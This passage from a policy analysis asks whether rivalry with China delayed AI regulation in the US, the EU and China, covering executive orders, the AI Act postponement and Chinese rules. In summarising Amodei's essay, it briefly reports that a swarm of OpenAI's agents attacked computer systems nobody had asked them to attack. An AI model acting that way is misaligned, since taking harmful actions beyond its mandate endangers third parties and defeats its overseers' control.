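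State legislators also heard the China argument, from some of the same lobbyists, but they still passed laws. At most, the argument made those laws softer. Legislators may have given it less weight because they are not responsible for national security.

### The security order of 2026

The federal government's own move towards oversight began with Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic limited in April 2026 because of what it could do to software security. This "set off alarm bells" in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks, according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

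Trump declined to sign the resulting order on 21 May, saying that it would get in the way of America's lead over China. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) complicates the story of the telephone call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. It reports that officials had believed Sacks supported the order until the night before the signing, when he began to worry that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. On his podcast that month, Sacks said that government approval of models before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already keeping such models from the public. He accused "doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. These are objections to regulators and do not depend on competition with China.

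The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump to talk him out of signing. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) describes more mundane complaints from the industry. One source asked why the Treasury, which has little record in testing software, would lead the search for vulnerabilities. The source also said it was unclear whether companies could still share a model with allied governments while the US government was examining it.

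The White House's final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated 2 June. It orders a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

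Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found this text nearly identical to the May draft, apart from the period of access. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with each model. Technology companies had pushed for 14, according to reports that Pigman cites. The final order reduced the maximum to 30 days, which would count as weakening if the order were binding.

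China's position can hardly have changed in the twelve days between the cancelled ceremony and the signature. But the review became shorter, and its length was what companies had complained about. A shorter review also delays America less, so the change is consistent with Trump's stated worry, but it matches the industry's objections more closely.

### The dispute over slowing down

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, found empirical support for the letter's premise that AI research was rapidly becoming automated.

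On 12 September Amodei published an essay that took the letter's title as its theme. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
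2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei agrees with the White House that there is a race and that the United States should stay ahead. They disagree about whether restraint would lose the country its lead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not.

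Trump answered the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China. He said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but named no rule, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). By 14 September he was calling attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and saying he was the only guardrail AI needed (The Irish Times, 2026, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’*).

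A longer version of the Associated Press story, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), quotes Speaker Mike Johnson as favouring "some guardrails" and calling a meeting with industry leaders a top priority. But he added that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, said Congress should act at once to slow AI development. Neither said what a law should contain. Sacks told the company leaders that they didn't need a law because they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Amodei's essay had already warned that some agreements between competitors may be illegal without government support.

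In the spring, before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Transformer. He posted this around the time Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with Chinese scientists. Yet Bessent had also warned the banks about Mythos, and his department leads the new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. He seems to have regarded security checks as part of staying ahead.

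Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September and still opposed a slowdown afterwards. He argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*). Two days later, six companies signed an accord with him at the White House, making voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

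Amodei's third step also made some progress. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington that month, and the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down wider cooperation on safety soon after the visit.

On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government powers over the pace of frontier development. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supports keeping export controls. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.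 Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, a difference Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter, citing Reuters.

Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that an industry leader was seeking rules that would suit itself. Karpf (2026) had already raised the question of self-interest in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first asked for a slower race. But Karpf wanted public regulation and concluded that nobody should leave the pace to Amodei, while Sacks used a similar suspicion to argue against the law. Sacks's charge repeats Vance's point in Paris about established companies, and neither depends on China.

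### Do leaders believe it?

Companies have used the China argument to seek government funding and oppose regulation. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". More recently, the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, has run advertisements warning of an AI race with China, and its head has argued that uncoordinated state laws would let China surge ahead. Leading the Future, a political fund set up by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

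Money and staff from technology companies also reach the administration. Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". Several large technology companies gave $1 million each to Trump's inauguration. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and has supported think tanks that favoured stricter chip controls. Transformer therefore had less reason to be suspicious of the China argument when that argument supported those controls.

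Officials can sincerely believe the race argument even when it is useful to companies. Some Biden officials acted on it by restricting what American chip companies could sell to China, even though China was one of their largest markets. According to Fortune, Sacks sees the race as potentially existential. He also thinks that any federal regulation would hurt American companies, so he would probably oppose most rules even if he changed his mind about China.

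In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, together with Musk, publicly supported slowing down AI, and Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies saw AI leadership as central to competition with China and dismissed the companies' worries as overblown or self-serving. This was an unusual test of the theory that politicians only repeat what companies tell them, because if Trump had used China merely as an excuse for doing what AI developers wanted, he should have softened his position when they did.

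The test is imperfect because Nvidia, investors and other companies still stood to gain from rapid development, and a chief executive can endorse a slowdown in public without lobbying for one. Trump might also have refused out of a general dislike of regulation. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the lobbying explanation.

### Counting the argument

No published study appears to count how often witnesses in AI hearings cite the race as a reason against regulation. Lobbying disclosures would not provide this count, because lobbyists list the bills and issues they worked on, not their arguments. The comments on the AI Action Plan would be a better source. The government published the more than 10,000 it received, so researchers could code which ones mention China, what each commenter requested, and whether the final plan included it.

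The amount of China-related business in Congress gives some indication of the race argument's power. The Asia Group's *The 119th Congress and China* (2025) reports roughly 50 hearings focused on China in 2023 and nearly 40 in 2024, when Congress also debated over 800 China-related bills, resolutions and amendments. The House passed 25 China bills in one week that September, but nearly all failed in the Senate.

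These figures cover every subject from trade to TikTok, not just AI. They still cast doubt on the Washington saying that one can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Doing so evidently helps to get hearings and House votes, but it seldom produces a law. The failed ten-year ban suggests that this applies to laws that would remove AI rules as well as to laws that would add them.

### Rules that rivalry produced

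Fear of losing the AI race produced Washington's most important binding AI rules and led the government to regulate its own companies sooner. In October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer traces the policy partly to officials' concerns about AGI and partly to a 2021 commission, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, which warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition.

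The Biden and Trump administrations both claimed to be protecting the American lead, but they disagreed over later export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a wider rule on exports of chips and advanced models to most of the world, due to apply from 15 May. Two days before that date, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would stifle American innovation.

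The same disagreement divided Congress. Tarun Chhabra, one of the Biden officials behind the first chip controls, who had since moved to Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that the Biden administration had not acted decisively enough. Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee the following June that America "must win the AI race", and pointed to smuggling and loopholes in the controls.

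Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the bill would damage the global market for American chips. The act would have required chip companies to provide a certification before selling advanced chips to about two dozen countries, including China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the 2025 defence bill, but the final version left it out.

Congress had also left preemption out of that bill. In one month, it rejected both a measure to free AI companies from state rules and a measure to restrict chip companies more tightly, though supporters had promoted each as a way to beat China. The race argument alone cannot explain both results. The rejection of the chip measure is more consistent with lobbying, since Nvidia had opposed it.

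Security testing of frontier models is a weaker example of a rule caused by rivalry. It began under Biden, when the government set up a process to mirror the safety institutes abroad, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation now tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. The June 2026 order is the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing how advanced systems affect security, according to another law firm's note, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Rivalry contributed to the order, since it also aims to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. But Mythos prompted the order, and developers may still refuse to take part.

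### What was late, and why

The table lists the main American measures, and its last column compares race pressure with other causes.

| Measure | What happened | How well race pressure explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Revoked, January 2025 | Partly; the party had promised repeal on other grounds |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Weakly; the governor gave other reasons |
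| RAISE Act (New York) | Weakened, and starting date moved to 2027 | Weakly; lobbying and a common standard with California fit better |
| Colorado's AI Act | Postponed, August 2025 | Very weakly; the dispute was about costs |
| Wider chip export rule | Rescinded two days before it applied | Ambiguous; both sides invoked the race |
| Binding federal rules for frontier models | Not passed by December 2026 | Substantially for the president, less clearly for Congress |

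The last row matters most because Congress is slow to regulate technology even when nobody mentions China. It has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, partly because of disagreement over whether the law should override stricter state rules. The same question held up Obernolte's AI bill while he looked for a Democratic partner. Congress would probably have been slow to regulate AI even if China had no AI industry.

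Uncertainty about AI's effects also delayed regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates had long asked for little more than transparency laws and chip controls because AI's most serious effects were not yet visible. Few policymakers therefore wanted to act, and it was hard to know what a good rule would be. This explanation fits 2023 and 2024 well but is less convincing after Mythos, when the danger was specific enough for the Treasury to summon bankers.

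Race pressure may also have delayed regulation indirectly. Companies and Republican leaders used China to argue for federal preemption of state AI rules, Democrats resisted it, and the dispute held up a federal law that members of both parties said they wanted. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal oversight set out preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which its safety duties would depend. If Congress enacted the proposal as written, state rules would be removed before most of the federal system existed.

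Trump's own refusals are the best American evidence that the AI race creates pressure against regulation. He gave the same reason to different audiences in May and September 2026, the second time against the stated wishes of leading developers. He still signed a version of the May order within two weeks and accepted a voluntary accord in the autumn, but he has consistently resisted binding requirements on companies.

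Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *Lawfare*'s *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but describes a federal standard as possible. The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto any new bill. If he did so because of China, after both chambers had approved it, the veto would be a much clearer American example of race pressure delaying regulation than any so far.

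## European Union: why the AI Act's main duties were postponed

The European Union is the clearest case of regulatory delay because it passed an AI law with fixed dates and then moved them. The main duties of its AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them by 12 to 16 months. European politicians had been warning for two years that regulation was holding Europe back, but the official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

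### The old timetable and the new one

The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these stand alone, and the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses people for loans. Others are built into products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. A company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make sure it is accurate and secure.

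The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but set later dates for its duties to take effect. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of those dates.

| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | None |
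| Duties for general-purpose models (such as those behind ChatGPT) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
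| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The delay will also exempt some systems indefinitely. High-risk systems that are on the market before the duties apply do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. For example, a recruitment program first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original timetable. Now the company can keep selling the same version for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The delay therefore weakens the law as well as postponing it, though it is hard to say by how much, because companies update software often and a large enough update ends the exemption.

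### What else changed

Some of the AI Act's rules still took effect as planned. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable the same day.

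The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office's officials can enter a company's offices, copy its records and impose daily penalties.

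Other changes weakened the Act. Companies must now support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes some product features, such as those used only for convenience, from the high-risk category. Machinery moves almost entirely from the AI Act to its own safety law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

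### From the Draghi report to the vote

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. His first priority was to close the innovation gap with the United States and China, and he warned that too much regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes this warning as part of the background to the amendment.

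In February 2025 the Commission made reducing regulatory burdens a central aim. In its work programme for that year, it promised a fourth-quarter package to simplify digital laws.

Calls to "stop the clock" on the AI Act followed that summer. In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for a pause and complained that the Act would apply before common standards existed. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year postponement. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete.

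The Commission replied that there would be no pause. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August, despite heavy criticism from parts of the AI industry, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. In September Draghi said that the EU should pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks. In October the heads of EU governments asked the Commission for more "ambitious simplification packages", including one for digital laws.

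The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, five weeks after its call for evidence closed. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The Council, which represents national governments, and Parliament's committees preferred fixed dates and chose these two.

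Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied. The process took about eight months, compared with about three years for the AI Act.

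### Late standards and missing authorities

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding duty.

The standards were already late when the Commission proposed the delay, which is what we would expect if missing standards caused it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission refused a pause in July 2025, before the second missed deadline, and proposed one in November, after it.

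Governments were also late to appoint national authorities, which should have been in place by August 2025, when the Act's governance rules began to apply. The European Parliament and Council cited both problems as their reasons for postponing the dates, and wrote that keeping to August 2026 would have risked a significant increase in costs. Fear of China does not explain why a government is slow to appoint a regulator, though a government that disliked the Act had little reason to hurry.

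The EU has also postponed rules when no race was involved. In 2023 it gave makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet stricter safety rules, largely because there were too few organisations to certify the devices. So the EU would probably have postponed at least some of the AI Act's duties even without foreign competition.

But the EU could have applied the duties for high-risk systems on time without the missing standards. The duties for general-purpose models applied on time, although these models had no harmonised standards either and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission pointed companies to a code of practice instead. For high-risk systems, it could have written "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute for standards. The legislators listed these specifications and the Commission's own guidance among the things that were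 late.

The final law also ties its dates less closely to the standards than the proposal did. If all the standards were ready in January 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun that July under the proposal, but they still begin in December under the final law. But because the dates are fixed, the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The EU's data protection bodies had accepted that some delay might be justified but warned against making core duties depend too heavily on standards, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

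### Fear of falling behind

If the main cause was fear of the United States and China, we would expect EU leaders to have cited that fear and to have relaxed the rules that mattered most to competition. The evidence that they cited it is mixed. Draghi compared Europe with both countries at length. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial uses of AI, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE. The EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said "we cannot afford to pay the price for failing to keep up", quoted in Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*, but he was talking about the demands of a changing world and did not name a rival.

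The law's statement of reasons mentions competitiveness only in a passage about standards that would help companies comply with several laws at once, and never mentions the United States or China. This is weak evidence against race pressure as a cause, since legislators are unlikely to state in a law that they acted out of fear.

Missing standards explain the EU's choice of which rules to postpone better than the AI race does. The race between the United States and China is mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models, and the EU kept its rules for those on schedule. It postponed rules on software that scores exams and sorts job applications, and those rules have little bearing on who builds the best model.

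Race pressure could still explain the postponement if European leaders hope to compete by using AI in industries where Europe is strong, such as machinery, cars and medical equipment. A government with that aim would relax the rules for industrial users first. It would have less reason to relax the rules for general-purpose models, which burden foreign developers more than European ones because most leading models come from American or Chinese companies. The special treatment of machinery and Merz's argument both fit this explanation.

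The timing also suggests that competitiveness mattered. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline for the standards, the Commission promised to simplify digital laws. The missed deadlines can therefore explain why the Omnibus included a delay, but not the whole Omnibus. They also don't explain why the EU relaxed the duty to train staff, which needed no harmonised standard.

However, the Commission estimated that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, which would do little to help Europe catch up. Leaders who expected the delay to improve Europe's position must have hoped for other benefits, such as greater investment.

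The evidence is consistent with the view that late standards gave the EU a practical reason to postpone the high-risk duties, and that concern about competitiveness made postponement more attractive than quickly writing substitute specifications. The evidence does not show whether the EU would have chosen a shorter delay if it had worried less about other countries.

### What lobbyists asked for

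If lobbying determined the outcome, the final law should match what companies asked for, particularly where their requests went beyond the Commission's proposal. The table compares the law with the main positions, as summarised by Niestadt.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Adopted |
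| CCIA Europe | Twelve months' grace for marking AI-generated content | Four months |
| Telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA | High-risk duties to start one year after standards are ready | Rejected |
| SME United, a small-business group | Dates that depend on standards and official guidance | Rejected |
| Several business organisations | AI rules for regulated products to move into each product's own law | Adopted for machinery; only possible exemptions for most other products |
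| Civil society groups | No reopening of the AI Act | Rejected |
| Civil society groups | Providers must still register systems they judge not to be high-risk | Adopted in simplified form |

The dates were already the latest possible in the Commission's proposal, and the Council and Parliament had their own reason to fix them, which was to let companies plan with certainty. The exact match on dates may therefore not be the success for American technology companies that it appears to be. On marking, the legislators moved away from what CCIA Europe wanted, cutting the grace period from the Commission's proposed six months to four.

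Companies may have had more influence before the proposal appeared. In the call for evidence, business representatives asked the Commission to revise the dates, while NGOs and citizens objected. Small businesses mostly asked for guidance and support instead of changes to the law. The Commission chose to change the dates. European companies had argued for this on competitiveness grounds, so race pressure may have reached the Commission partly through lobbying.

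### Pressure from Washington

The Polish institute PISM attributes the amendment to American pressure, and the US government did apply pressure. In February 2025, the month of Vance's Paris speech, Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

The order of events makes it unlikely that US pressure began the process. Draghi published his report two months before Trump won the 2024 election. Commerce Secretary Lutnick offered tariff relief on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission had proposed the Omnibus. His offer may have encouraged Parliament and the Council to pass the Omnibus, but it cannot have prompted the proposal, though earlier threats might have.

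US pressure is also a poor explanation for the content of the changes. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule and gave the AI Office new powers over AI on large online platforms. A concession to Washington would probably have relaxed the rules in both areas, because the leading Western companies in both are mostly American. American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe, such as recruitment software, do benefit from the delay, but so do their European competitors.

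The lack of official evidence is unsurprising, because the EU would hardly admit in a law that it had given in to a trade threat. Minutes or correspondence showing that negotiators discussed the dates for the high-risk duties with American officials would make a stronger case.

### Too little protection or too much law

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presented the changes as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Critics disagree about whether keeping those provisions was enough, or even desirable.

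Consumer and civil rights groups think the EU gave up protections. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the proposal went far beyond "targeted modification". It objected to the delay, the weaker training duty and the wider use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its partner LobbyControl called the proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

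Both groups were criticising the Commission's version, and Parliament and the Council changed some of what the groups disliked. They restored registration in a simpler form, kept a duty on companies to support staff training, and allowed the use of sensitive data only when strictly necessary. The objection to the delay still stands, because a person rejected by recruitment software will lack the Act's main safeguards for another 16 months, though data protection and anti-discrimination law continue to apply.

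The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, criticises the Omnibus for changing too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time.

Her description fits the core duties, whether or not she is right that they are excessive. The Omnibus does not generally lower the requirements on risk management, data or accuracy, so most companies will eventually face much the same demands as before. This is also evidence against race pressure as the main cause. A government convinced that these requirements would make it lose to foreign rivals would have reason to cut them, because a 16-month delay only postpones the loss.

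The EU may still cut the high-risk duties. The Commission described the Omnibus as the first step in simplifying its digital laws, to be followed by a review of their combined effects. Companies that find the duties too demanding can use this review to ask for further changes before December 2027. If the standards are ready by then, the EU will not be able to cite their absence as a reason to postpone the duties again.

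## China and nine other countries compared

Fear of falling behind does not always delay AI rules. China is the main challenger to the United States, yet its first binding rules on AI services took effect nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the nine other countries compared below, four passed general AI laws between December 2024 and December 2025, while three dropped or never introduced binding rules they had planned.

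### Rules for one technology at a time

China regulates AI by type of service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued all four main sets of rules jointly with other agencies.

| Subject | Draft | Final text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2022 | November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
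| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |

The recommendation rules let users switch off personalised suggestions and forbid platforms from using algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Services that can sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The rules on synthetic media require labels on realistic fakes and consent from anyone whose face or voice a user wants to edit. The generative AI rules make providers of public chatbots responsible for their systems' output and training data. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has also needed a visible label in many cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

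These rules rest on three general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* explains. The legislature amended the cybersecurity law in 2025 to cover AI. Chambers concludes that the basic structure was largely in place by the end of that year, as forecast in China's 2017 plan.

China was fast by international standards too. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts the days from ChatGPT's release to each government's response. Italy's privacy regulator acted after about 120 days, and China's generative AI rules took effect after 258. Biden signed his executive order after 334, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act after 373. The post attributes much of the difference to existing powers. Italy used data protection law, and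 China built on its two earlier sets of rules. Chinese agencies can also issue such rules without a legislative vote, so their speed is weak evidence of how much pressure the government felt from the race.

### What changed between draft and final text

The generative AI rules became much milder in the three months between the draft and the final version.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
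|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public has no access to the system |
| Accuracy of output | Content had to be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Providers had to guarantee its truth and accuracy | Providers must take effective steps to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
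| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in some cases | No amounts; other laws apply |

The final text also added passages that encourage innovation, and the agencies responsible for economic planning, science and industry signed it alongside the internet regulator. The rules were weakened but not delayed, since they took effect only four months after the draft appeared.

Race pressure is a plausible cause, because Chinese companies had just learned from ChatGPT how far behind they were. But the draft also required a language model's output to always be true, which no developer could guarantee, so even a regulator with no interest in the race would have had to change that duty. The exemption for research is better evidence of race pressure, since it let laboratories develop models without meeting the rules first. However, the agency mainly polices what the public reads, so it had little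 reason to regulate systems the public cannot use.

### The general law that has not arrived

In June 2023 and again in 2024, China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. Its 2025 legislative plan omitted the bill and referred only to legislative work on the healthy development of AI.

Officials returned to the subject in 2026, at first cautiously. In March, the head of the legislature's standing committee promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The justice minister, He Rong, also spoke that month of speeding up research, with the aim of fostering technological innovation through a better legal framework, according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).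 Both officials promised less than the State Council had planned three years earlier, when it expected to have a draft.

By May the State Council was promising to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) mentions no date for a bill, although the same agenda commits the State Council to submit an amendment to the road traffic law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, repeated the promise of a "basic and comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports the remarks, notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI.

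This counts as a "bill not introduced" delay under the definitions used here. The State Council did not publicly explain why it took the bill off its list. It may have worried about burdening Chinese developers, or it may have decided that narrower rules worked well enough or that the technology was changing too fast for a general law.

### Two readings of the Chinese record

On one reading, China shows that rivalry does not stop countries from regulating AI. It adopted binding rules while trailing the United States, and it added more after October 2022, when Washington cut off its supply of advanced chips. Race pressure must have been strong in those years. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan published in 2026 was the first five-year plan since those export controls began.

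The other reading is that rivalry made the rules lighter and shaped what they cover. The regulator softened the generative AI rules, the cabinet shelved the general law, and the government's main AI policy is to spread the technology quickly. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, issued in August 2025, calls for faster adoption across almost all of industry and society over the following decade.

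The readings are compatible because Chinese rules deal mainly with matters the government would want to control even without a foreign rival. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is a problem for the Party whichever country has the best models. The rules contain much less about dangers that the most powerful models might pose before their public release, which is where regulation would be most likely to slow China in the race. China's record therefore disproves the claim that a country under race pressure will not regulate AI, but it does not show that such a country will accept rules that hold back its best developers.

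### China's bid to lead global governance

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it on 6 November 2026. At the same meeting, lawmakers passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and revised the Water Law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China still had no general AI law of its own at that point, and a shortage of legislative time does not seem to be the reason.

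China's bid fits Smuha's idea of a race to regulate, but Chinese state media present it as a service to other countries. China Daily's *China's AI governance plans hailed amid rising global regulatory challenges* (2026) quotes experts who want a more "just and equitable" system and see China's initiatives as a significant contribution. Either way, rivalry gives a government a reason to act early. But founding an organisation places little burden on China's developers, so it is weaker evidence that China is willing to regulate than a binding duty at home would be.

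### Nine countries in one table

The nine countries include wealthy US allies, large emerging economies and two countries far from the frontier of AI research. The table lists the latest major step by each government or parliament, with its date, because a government can revive a bill that an earlier one abandoned.

| Country | First AI strategy | Main bill or law | Status | Type of delay | Government's reason | Strongest rival explanation |
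|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
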